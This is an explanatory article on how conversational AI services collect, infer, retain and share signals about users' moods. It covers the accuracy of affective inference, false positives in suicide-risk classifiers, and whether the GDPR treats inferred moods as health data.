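# Continuous monitoring of users' moods by conversational AI: consent, data retention and access

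## What mood-related signals are and how chatbots come to hold them

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are general assistants that people use for work, homework and practical questions. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, so the same product can be both an assistant and a companion. Most chatbots run on the provider's servers, and the provider usually keeps what its users write.

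Chat records contain mood-related signals, which are recorded items that indicate a person's emotional state, whether the person stated it or a system inferred it. Providers have held these signals for as long as they have kept chats, but systems that read them continuously are newer. These systems adjust replies, look for suicidal users, or carry what came up in one conversation into the next. Law and company policy only partly settle whether users have agreed to this, how long the signals are kept, and who else can get them.

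### How many people confide in chatbots

Survey estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support, companionship or similar purposes range from 4% to 33%, mostly because the researchers asked about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share getting emotional support at one in five among under-30s. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a figure of 27%, but its survey of adult internet users also counted anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed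 had used AI for emotional purposes, including social interaction, in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. One adult in ten is probably the best rough figure for emotional support in the narrow sense, at least in the United States.

Young people are more likely to ask chatbots for emotional help, and the number who do is growing. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had turned to a chatbot, 63% had told nobody, so for some of them the chat log may be the only record that anything was wrong.

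Providers count messages or conversations, not people. Newsday reported that OpenAI classed 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026 as "self-expression", more than double the share in August 2024. The category includes casual chat and relationship advice as well as personal reflection. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations and found that in about 6% of them, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. Much of that guidance was about careers and money, so the figure is a poor proxy for distress.

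People confide in chatbots without much trust that the conversations are private. Of the users Elon University surveyed, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 31% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that their conversations were confidential.

### Stated, inferred and behavioural signals

A person who types "I can't sleep" explicitly gives the chatbot a mood-related signal. She knows she gave it and can usually find it again in her chat history. The message still needs interpreting, because she may be writing fiction, joking or asking on behalf of a friend.

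An inferred signal is an estimate of a user's emotional state that software makes from their text, voice or behaviour, such as a distress score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 or the label "low mood". The general term for such an estimate is affective inference. The user may not know that the estimate exists, and it can be wrong.

The other signals come from behaviour, such as hours of use, the timing of messages and tone of voice. Companies collect much of this data as a by-product of running a service. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists dates and times of access, time zone, features used and uploaded audio among the data the company collects. The range of data collected is also widening. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes an optional ChatGPT feature, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, that keeps a record of the apps and websites a person uses.

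A 2 a.m. timestamp recorded for security becomes a mood-related signal when a person or program treats it as a sign of insomnia. That inference can be wrong, because a nurse on night shifts generates the same timestamps as a man who lies awake worrying. Behavioural signals are hard to list in advance because almost any usage record can become one, depending on the analysis.

### The path of one message

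*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) describes an invented girl who tells a chatbot at 2 a.m. that she is too stressed to sleep, and who is calm twenty minutes later. Moore, Kelly and Dvir, two psychologists and a child psychiatrist, consider this pattern very common. An adult version of the scene helps show where a user's words go.

Ruth, an invented user aged 34, has a personal account with a general assistant. At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning in June, she types, "I can't sleep again. I keep thinking about Dad." Her service is a composite of the large providers, and real ones differ at every step. According to Axios, Apple handles requests on the user's device when it can, which would remove several of the stages below.

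The message first goes into the chat log on the provider's servers, along with the time, the type of device and a rough location. Ruth can see it there, and so can anyone who picks up her unlocked phone. Employees with the right access could read it, and outside firms potentially could too. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists providers of hosting, customer service and safety services among the vendors to which the company discloses personal data. If Ruth's employer had supplied the account, its administrators could also open the conversation.

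Next the service uses a language model to write a reply. *A view from DC*, a 2026 column by Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that such models are "stateless", meaning they retain nothing of an exchange once they have produced their output. The app around the model therefore searches what it has stored about Ruth for anything relevant and sends it to the model with her message. If she mentioned a funeral in March, the model may receive that too. The provider may log everything sent to the model, along with intermediate steps that Ruth never sees but its engineers could inspect. This material might include inferences about her mood, and Zweifel-Keegan argues that privacy rules covering only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss it.

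A safety classifier, a model that scores conversations for signs of danger such as suicidal intent, may check the same text. Ruth's message would probably score low because she writes about grief and sleeplessness, not about harming herself. A high score could change which model answers her. OpenAI (2025) described a router that moves conversations showing acute distress to models the company considers better suited to them. ChatGPT may also produce what OpenAI calls a safety summary, a short, time-limited note that carries safety-relevant context into later conversations. Staff who run the safety systems could see the score and the note, but Ruth would see only the reply.

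Chatbots can also hold mood-related signals in memory, a product feature that stores facts from past chats to shape later replies. When ChatGPT's memory began in 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its successor, a background process that draws on many conversations, needs no request, and revises what it holds over time. The company designed the 2026 version with "multi-year time horizons" in mind. For Ruth, it might store a line such as "lost her father in March, sleeping badly". She can read and correct a summary of what the service remembers, but the summary may leave things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting the night's chat does not necessarily delete a memory that the service saved from it.

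Most messages probably never undergo human review, in which staff or contractors read users' conversations. A high safety score or a suspected breach of the rules could lead to a review. Ruth could also prompt one without quite meaning to, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each of Claude's replies share the conversation with Anthropic. The company's researchers checked some of their automated grading by hand, using feedback conversations that users had given them permission to review. If Ruth presses thumbs-up at 2:30 because the reply was kind, she sends Anthropic her account of her father, and someone may read it.

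Ruth's words may finally enter a training set, the text a provider uses to build later models. OpenAI says it may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and that it does not train on business accounts by default. The people who prepare the data could see Ruth's words, perhaps without her name. A long conversation that mentions the hospital, the date and her street might still identify her, although two sentences about "Dad" would not.

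Under European data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For Ruth's personal account, the chatbot company is the controller and the firm that hosts its servers is a processor. For a workplace account, the employer is normally the controller and the chatbot company is its processor. OpenAI therefore excludes content it processes for business customers from its European consumer policy and refers to its agreements with those customers instead. The difference matters to Ruth because the controller must answer her if she asks for access or deletion.

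Each record also has its own retention period, the time a provider keeps it before deleting it. By morning, Ruth's two sentences may exist as a log entry, a classifier score and a line in memory, and later as a training example. How long the company keeps "the message" therefore depends on which of these records is meant.

### What a linked record adds

A reader can learn very little from Ruth's message alone. She may have had coffee too late, or her father may be dead, ill or coming to stay.

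Suppose instead that the reader has two years of her chats. In March she asked for help with a eulogy. She had rarely written after eleven at night before then, but she began writing between one and four in the morning several times a week. By early May that had mostly stopped. In mid-May she asked about the effects of coming off an antidepressant, and three weeks later the night-time messages resumed. The previous year she had described a spell of depression that began with the same sleeplessness. From this record, the reader could infer a bereavement, a change of medication and a possible relapse, none of which she mentioned outright in her June message. Mood-related signals about one person, linked over weeks or years, form a longitudinal profile.

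The gain comes from comparing Ruth with her own past, so that her habit of working late is not mistaken for a symptom, and from comparing the changes with dated events. Anthropic gives an example from within a single chat, in which a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. The newer model replied that they did not, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

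Safety is the strongest argument for making such links across conversations. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look ordinary until it is read alongside earlier signs of distress. The company tested safety summaries on cases where the risk emerged over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI wrote those cases to imitate high-risk situations, so the results are better evidence that context helps when the danger is real than evidence about people like Ruth, who is grieving but in no danger. A system with a long record of her conversations has more chances to misread her. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without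 the summaries, which is reassuring about the quality of the replies but does not show how often the system raises false alarms.

The same links make the record more sensitive. A stranger who obtained the June message would learn that Ruth had a bad night. With the profile, the stranger would have something close to a psychiatric history, which Ruth never wrote down in one place and may not know exists.

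### Three reasons to monitor

Public debate about "AI that reads your emotions" tends to conflate three practices that serve different parties and can have different consequences.

When a service monitors mood to respond well, it uses what it infers only within the conversation. It infers that Ruth is grieving and answers gently, or avoids a cheerful suggestion about Father's Day. If the inference is wrong, she gets an odd reply and can correct it.

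Monitoring to detect danger is meant to identify whether Ruth, or somebody near her, may come to harm. It overlaps with the first practice, since a safety summary is created because of danger and used to change the chatbot's replies. But it can also have consequences outside the chat. For example, OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when it detects a serious safety concern. Users don't fully control this monitoring. OpenAI states that switching off ChatGPT's memory does not switch off the limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations. One argument for this is that somebody planning suicide has a motive to turn the monitoring off. However, one respondent told Elon University that AI was a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". People who value a chatbot for that reason are the people danger monitoring is meant for, but they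 may stop confiding in it when they learn that action is possible.

Profiling for another purpose uses the signals for something outside the conversation, such as choosing advertisements or assessing an applicant. Data protection lawyers call this secondary use, meaning that the data serves a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it. Choosing advertisements based on Ruth's sleeplessness would be secondary use, because she wrote to get through the night. Axios reports that Meta says it can use conversations with its assistant to personalise advertising, except those on certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion. In the United States, OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users.

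How much such promises protect Ruth depends on how a system classifies her two sentences. Meta's exclusion applies if the system labels them "health", but may not if it labels them "family". An advertising system can also exploit a bad night without a distress score, because the words "can't sleep" are enough to select an advertisement for a mattress or a sleeping aid.

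## How mood is inferred over time and how often the inference is wrong

A common way to estimate someone's mood from a chat is to give the text to a language model and ask it for a label, such as whether the user seems lonely, or a number, such as how pleasant her mood is on a scale from 1 to 9. Researchers have tried both on real users over periods of weeks. The estimates are useful for describing large groups but much less reliable for judging one person on one night. Errors matter most when a system looks for something rare, such as suicidal planning, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

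### From a message to an estimate

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a system OpenAI has published that labels conversations using 25 classifiers. Each classifier is a written question for a language model. A filter first removes every conversation not in English. Five broad classifiers then check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence on the chatbot. If any of them returns a yes, narrower classifiers look for specific cues, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "sweetie". Otherwise the process stops, which saves a lot of computing on chats with little emotional content.

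Ruth's message, "I can't sleep again. I keep thinking about Dad", would probably count as vulnerability. It is less clear whether it counts as seeking support, since she doesn't ask for anything.

In the standard version, one flagged message is enough to label the whole conversation, so longer chats are more likely to be labeled by mistake. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis. They validated each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of any one conversation.

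Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, describe an experimental companion chatbot that estimates a person's mood as three numbers: valence (how pleasant the mood is), arousal (how activated the person is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). For example, anger and gloom are both unpleasant, but anger is higher in arousal.

The user types or dictates an account of something that happened. A small model classifies the event as simple or as having several interacting parts, and selects a matching set of instructions. For a simple event, a larger model analyzes what the situation meant to the user, what she had wanted or expected, how events differed from that, and how well she could cope. It then converts this analysis into the three numbers.

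Quan, Ding and colleagues chose the model's instructions by experiment in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026). Three raters compared the answers that four sets of instructions produced for 30 real-life events, without knowing which set had produced which answer. The version that simply asked the model to name the emotion usually ranked last.

### What voice adds

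Some systems analyze only the words a person speaks, so they miss cues in the voice, such as trembling. PAIR converted speech to text in the browser and stored no audio. Phang and colleagues also ran their classifiers on transcripts when they studied voice chats on ChatGPT.

A system that uses the sound of a user's voice can measure pitch, pace, loudness and pauses, and compare them with recordings of people whose moods or diagnoses are known. Some newer models, including the one behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, process audio directly, so engineers don't have to specify these features. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health*, a 2026 review, covers models that detect depression and other conditions from speech and other data. Few of the studies reviewed tested a model on outside data or followed patients forward in time, so the models' accuracy may not carry over to ordinary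 users. Detecting a disorder that lasts for months is also a different task from estimating someone's mood at a particular moment.

A user's choice of voice over text can be a misleading sign of mood. In 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most of OpenAI's classifiers returned positive results 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. But when researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A system that treated voice use as a sign of distress would therefore misread people who use it for practical reasons, such as talking while they cook.

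### Following one person across sessions

To track changes over time, a system has to attach its estimates to an account. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier each day, then fitted a straight line through the daily figures. A rising line meant that a growing share of that person's conversations triggered the classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed a clear increase. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives had caused it.

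This method stores labels and dates, so it can show a trend without keeping the user's words. It also discards the details that might explain the trend. If Ruth's line rose after her father's death and again after a change of medication, the two rises would look the same.

PAIR keeps some of those details. During setup, each participant describes a recent event and rates her own mood, which gives the model one example of how her language relates to her ratings. After each evening session, a model summarizes what the system has learned in a note of at most 150 words. The note includes recurring concerns, her recent corrections, and cases where the estimates differed from her own ratings. The model that makes later estimates receives this note.

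Over 14 days, Quan and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the error of the valence estimates, although in principle the system should become more accurate the longer someone uses it. Twelve of the 19 participants said the chatbot had forgotten things, and nine said their corrections didn't persist or that they had eventually stopped making them. With one participant, it treated an event from three days earlier as current. Another had mentioned some occasional activities during setup, and the chatbot kept assuming she was doing them. The test was short, and a chatbot with a better memory might do better, but a longer record doesn't guarantee greater accuracy.

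### Who shows emotion to a chatbot

The OpenAI and MIT project had two parts, an analysis of real ChatGPT use and a controlled trial. For the analysis, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without humans reviewing the text. They compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

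Emotional use was heavily concentrated in a small share of users. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. About 400 users had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the labels track something real on average, but it doesn't show how often they are right about an individual.

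*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

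People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised less. However, there was no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

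According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The trial had 981 participants, so the complaint about size seems weak, but it lacked a comparison group, which is a real limitation.

The trial also gives reason not to use hours of use as a measure of someone's mood. The correlation between total usage and the change in a person's social life was −0.22, so usage accounted for about 5% of the variation between people in that change. A provider could use that relationship to study its heaviest users as a group, but not to work out whether Ruth is lonely.

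### How often the estimate matches the person's own

The PAIR experiment tests accuracy more directly, because participants rated their own mood in every session without seeing the system's estimates. Quan and colleagues collected 1,093 self-ratings, each paired with a system estimate, from 19 American adults aged 18 to 33. On the nine-point scale, the estimates were off by an average of 1.2 points for valence, 1.3 for dominance and 1.65 for arousal.

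When the researchers reduced each scale to low or high, the system got valence (roughly, whether somebody felt good or bad) right 78% of the time, compared with 52% expected by chance. It was therefore wrong about one time in five. It got arousal right 62% of the time, only slightly better than the 55% expected by chance. After the supportive conversation, its arousal estimates were too low by more than a point on average. A chatbot with this bias would tend to overestimate how much it had calmed someone down.

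Participants noticed the problem with intensity. One said the system took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry. But how well understood they felt had little to do with the size of the numerical error. A system can produce a warm, relevant reply even when its estimate of the user's mood is poor, so Ruth's satisfaction with the reply is not good evidence that her profile is accurate.

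*ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, reports that ChatGPT often matches or beats practitioners at deciding whether a described case fits a diagnosis, but its accuracy is limited when estimating severity or assessing suicide risk. This makes it poorly suited to safety monitoring, which has to distinguish a sad user from one in danger.

### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in danger

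In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By October it had estimated how common these signs were and published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
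| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while the figure for messages includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. If OpenAI's 2025 rates still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI calls the rates initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. The rates count signs in text, not diagnoses, so they can include people who are not in danger and will miss those who hide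 that they are.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians rating whether the chatbot's replies were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how accurately suicidal users are detected, and it is little evidence of whether clinicians would agree on which users were at risk. It does show that experts often disagree about what a good reply looks like, which makes it harder to settle whether a system has handled a case correctly.

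Most later testing has also focused on models' replies. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises than older ones did, but they still sometimes helped with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. Safety classifiers face the same ambiguity, and one that ignores fiction to avoid flagging novelists will miss some people in danger.

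### What safety summaries record

The safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026 are meant to help with ambiguous cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which are supposed to include only facts relevant to suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Mental health professionals advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long to keep considering it.

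Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average is hard to interpret without the distribution of individual scores. It could mean that every note contained a trivial error, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest possible score of 1. The difference matters to users because a serious error could be a note that wrongly records a suicide attempt.

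OpenAI does not state who or what did the scoring, how long "a limited time" is, or whether users can see and correct their notes. It also does not report how often the system writes a note about someone who is in no danger. Readers cannot work this out from the scores, because a note can summarise a conversation accurately and still lead the chatbot to a wrong conclusion about the person.

There is little public evidence on missed cases either. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts without triggering an alert to the linked parent. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that most of the tests might have ended before the alerts became active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告*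 (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. It remains unclear whether the system failed to detect the danger or detected it and sent no alert.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. The error rates in this example are illustrative, not any provider's real figures. Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide, or 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs. The safety classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged.

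The classifier flags 1,350 of the people at risk and misses 150. Of the 998,500 people who are not at risk, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,335 total flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on specificity, the share of people not at risk whom the classifier correctly identifies as such. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies only specificity.

| Specificity | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
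| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 199,700 | 0.7% |
| 96% | 39,940 | 3% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |

The first two rows use specificities of 80% and 96%, the range that *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 review, reports for language models that screen for depression and anxiety. Those conditions are far more common than suicidal planning, so the same error rates make a smaller share of the flags wrong. OpenAI's system probably has a specificity above 99%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of users every week could not produce a raw count of 0.15%, so OpenAI must use a stricter test, add further checks or correct the total.

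*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* shows the effect in real chats, at a less extreme base rate. It used a language model classifier to find conversations related to mental health among 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 370 for comparison and disagreed on only 6%, so the question was fairly easy. The classifier had 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, yet only 67% of its flags were correct, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Those figures imply that about one in ten conversations in the sample concerned mental health. If the proportion had been 0.15%, fewer than 3% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct.

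OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. Tolerating them is reasonable if the consequences of a flag are mild. In the worked example, a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user, which is a good reason to offer a helpline number or answer more carefully. It is a much weaker reason to contact a parent or the police, because about seven in eight flagged users would not be at risk.

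### What happens when the check is repeated

Continuous monitoring gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake about the same person. Suppose it checks every user once a week with the same 99% specificity. Someone who is never at risk then has a 99% chance of getting through one week without a false flag. If each week's errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 52 weeks is 0.99^52, or about 59%, so about 41% of users who are never at risk would be falsely flagged at least once during the year.

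A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent from week to week. If it misreads a crime novelist's writing about death or someone's dark humour once, it will probably do so again. With a 1% weekly false-flag rate, the share of people wrongly flagged at least once in a year would be 1% if the errors always fell on the same people, and about 41% if they were independent. The true figure is probably between the two, but there is no good public data to narrow the range. Emotional cues are concentrated among a small group of ChatGPT users, which suggests that the figure could be well below 41%.

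Errors that cluster in fewer people are not necessarily a smaller problem. In the million-user example, there are roughly 519,000 false flags over the year whether errors are independent or fully clustered. If they are independent, about 406,000 people share the flags, and most get only one or two. If they are fully clustered, fewer than 10,000 people get one every week, and each of them acquires a record that looks like a persistent crisis. A reviewer might reasonably take 52 flags as stronger evidence than one, even though they all repeat the same mistake.

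An AI's memory can make its inferences about mood more or less accurate. A stored fact such as "is writing a crime novel" could prevent many false flags, but a mistaken note about a suicide attempt could make later ambiguous messages look more dangerous for as long as the note is kept.

### The dispute over outward signs

The error rates above depend on there being a right answer to compare each estimate with. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much outward signs reveal about emotions. Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, argued from the 1960s onwards that a few basic emotions have characteristic facial expressions that people recognise across cultures. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett reply that the connection between expression and emotion is too weak to support reliable inference. People often don't scowl when angry, and they also scowl when concentrating, so an observer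 needs to know the context. A similar objection applies to inferring emotion from voice, since people may speak fast because they are anxious, excited or late.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to text, because people can say how they feel and why. The PAIR results support the critics' emphasis on context. A method that scored individual words for emotional content was off by 1.68 points on valence, while PAIR's language model was off by 1.33 without special instructions and 1.20 with them. Quan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model's ability to interpret words in context.

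But typed words are still outward behaviour, and people adjust them for an audience. One PAIR participant began softening her wording because the system kept exaggerating her feelings, and another learned to state how strong a feeling was. The record then partly reflects how users have learned to handle the software. A user who knows that a classifier scans for suicidal language has an even stronger reason to change what she writes.

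Self-reports are imperfect too. People differ in how they use a nine-point scale and in how well they can identify their own emotions. One participant valued PAIR because it identified the cause of a feeling she couldn't name. When the estimate and the user's rating differ, the user usually knows better how she feels, but may not know better whether she is becoming ill. A system that always accepted "I'm fine" would miss users who say so when they are in danger.

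### Unequal errors across groups and languages

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a classifier has 99% specificity for nine users in ten and 97% for the rest, perhaps because their dialect or humour was rare in its training data. Its overall specificity would be 98.8%, but the smaller group would get false flags three times as often as everybody else. A classifier may also miss despair in people who express it in ways that were rare in its training data.

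The published tests show little about how large these differences are in practice. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and requiring users to hold more than 80% of their chats in English significantly reduced the group they could study. The PAIR participants were young Americans, most of them very familiar with AI, and Quan and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. They do not give error rates by language, ethnicity or diagnosis, and neither does OpenAI in its prevalence estimates.

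OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in multiple languages and detect problems from "subtle tone shifts". These judges look for faults in the chatbot's behaviour and don't diagnose users, but they depend on a similar ability to infer feelings from writing. Sarcasm, politeness and ways of complaining differ between languages, so a test in English is weak evidence that the inference works in Korean or Arabic.

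## Whether the law treats an inferred mood as sensitive data

In the European Union, a mood that a chatbot company infers from someone's messages probably counts as health data if it indicates something about their mental health, even if the inference is wrong. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers emotions inferred from a voice or a face, but not from typed words. In the United States, the main health privacy law doesn't apply to most consumer chatbots, and most of the protection comes from the laws of a few states.

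Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's possible justifications for processing an inferred mood depend on how the data is classified. It can process ordinary personal data for its own "legitimate interests", provided the user's interests don't outweigh them. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes data concerning health, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. The list omits legitimate interests but includes explicit consent, which is usually the most realistic exception for a consumer chatbot. Other exceptions cover health care and processing under laws that serve a substantial public interest.

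### Health data under the GDPR

The GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Its preamble adds that this includes past, current and future health and the risk of disease, whatever the source of the information. A diagnosis that a user types into a chatbot therefore qualifies, just as one in a doctor's letter would.

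Data that reveal health only indirectly are harder to classify. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, has dealt with indirect disclosure in several cases, none of them about chatbots.

The first case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), came from Lithuania, where an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners, so a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The CJEU accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link, but it rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". Article 9 therefore covers data that disclose a sensitive fact only by deduction.

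In 2023 the CJEU ruled on Facebook's practice of collecting data about its users' visits to other websites and linking that data to their accounts. It held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

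In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU applied this reasoning to health. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for processing customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court held that an order reveals information about health because it links an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses. It considered it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, even if the customer might have been buying for somebody else. According to the Court's press release, sellers must explain the processing clearly and ask for explicit consent.

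The most recent judgment, *Case C-474/24* (2026), limits what counts as health data. Four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names and bans. The CJEU decided that the fact of a doping violation and a ban is not, in principle, health data, and that even naming the substance is generally insufficient. The substance's name can become health data when combined with other information, for example that the athlete took it for a specific medical condition without applying for a therapeutic exemption. The data, together with whatever else is known, must therefore support a deduction about a person's health, not just speculation.

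### The argument that an inferred mood is health data

No CJEU judgment deals with affective inference, so the case for applying Article 9 has to be put together from these rulings. It has five premises:

1. A mood estimate attached to Ruth's account is personal data, because it relates to an identifiable person.
2. Health includes mental health.
3. Data concern health if they make it possible to deduce someone's health status.
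4. Ruth's mood estimates make such a deduction possible.
5. It doesn't matter whether the estimates are correct or whether the company wanted to know about her health.

If all five premises hold, the company needs an Article 9 exception before it can create or keep the estimates. The first two come directly from the text of the GDPR, and the third and fifth come from the judgments.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Sadness is not an illness, and a "sad" label from the evening Ruth's football team lost reveals about as little about her health as a doping ban reveals about an athlete's. But persistent low mood is a main symptom of depression. If the company holds months of "low mood" labels alongside messages about sleeplessness and an antidepressant, it can easily deduce depression. The premise is therefore doubtful for a single estimate but strong for a profile built up over time. It is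 also strong for a safety classifier's label such as "possible suicidal intent", which directly describes mental health.

A company probably can't defend itself by arguing that mood estimates, with error rates like PAIR's, are too unreliable to reveal anything. The Facebook ruling makes accuracy irrelevant, and *Lindenapotheke* accepts inferences that are only probable. Both rules are sensible because a false record of depression can harm Ruth as much as a true one if an insurer believes it.

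The closest decision by a regulator gives the argument less support. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not apply Article 9 outright. The authority still found violations, so the GDPR can restrict mood inference without classifying it as sensitive. The decision predates the Facebook and *Lindenapotheke* judgments, which would give a regulator deciding the same case now more reason to consider Article 9.

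#### Whether this makes every conversation sensitive

Critics object that the CJEU's reading has no clear limit. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* warned that the 2022 judgment could have significant practical implications because it covers any data that may indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* argues that *Lindenapotheke*, which also held that national law may let competitors sue over GDPR violations, may have unintended consequences for controllers.

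The objection is especially strong for chatbots. People mention headaches, partners and prayers while asking for help with a spreadsheet. The provider can't predict these remarks, so it can't separate them from the rest of the chat when it collects them. Under the Facebook ruling, one such remark could bring a whole chat log under Article 9. Providers would then ask every user for explicit consent at sign-up, most users would click through, and the special category would no longer distinguish sensitive data from other data.

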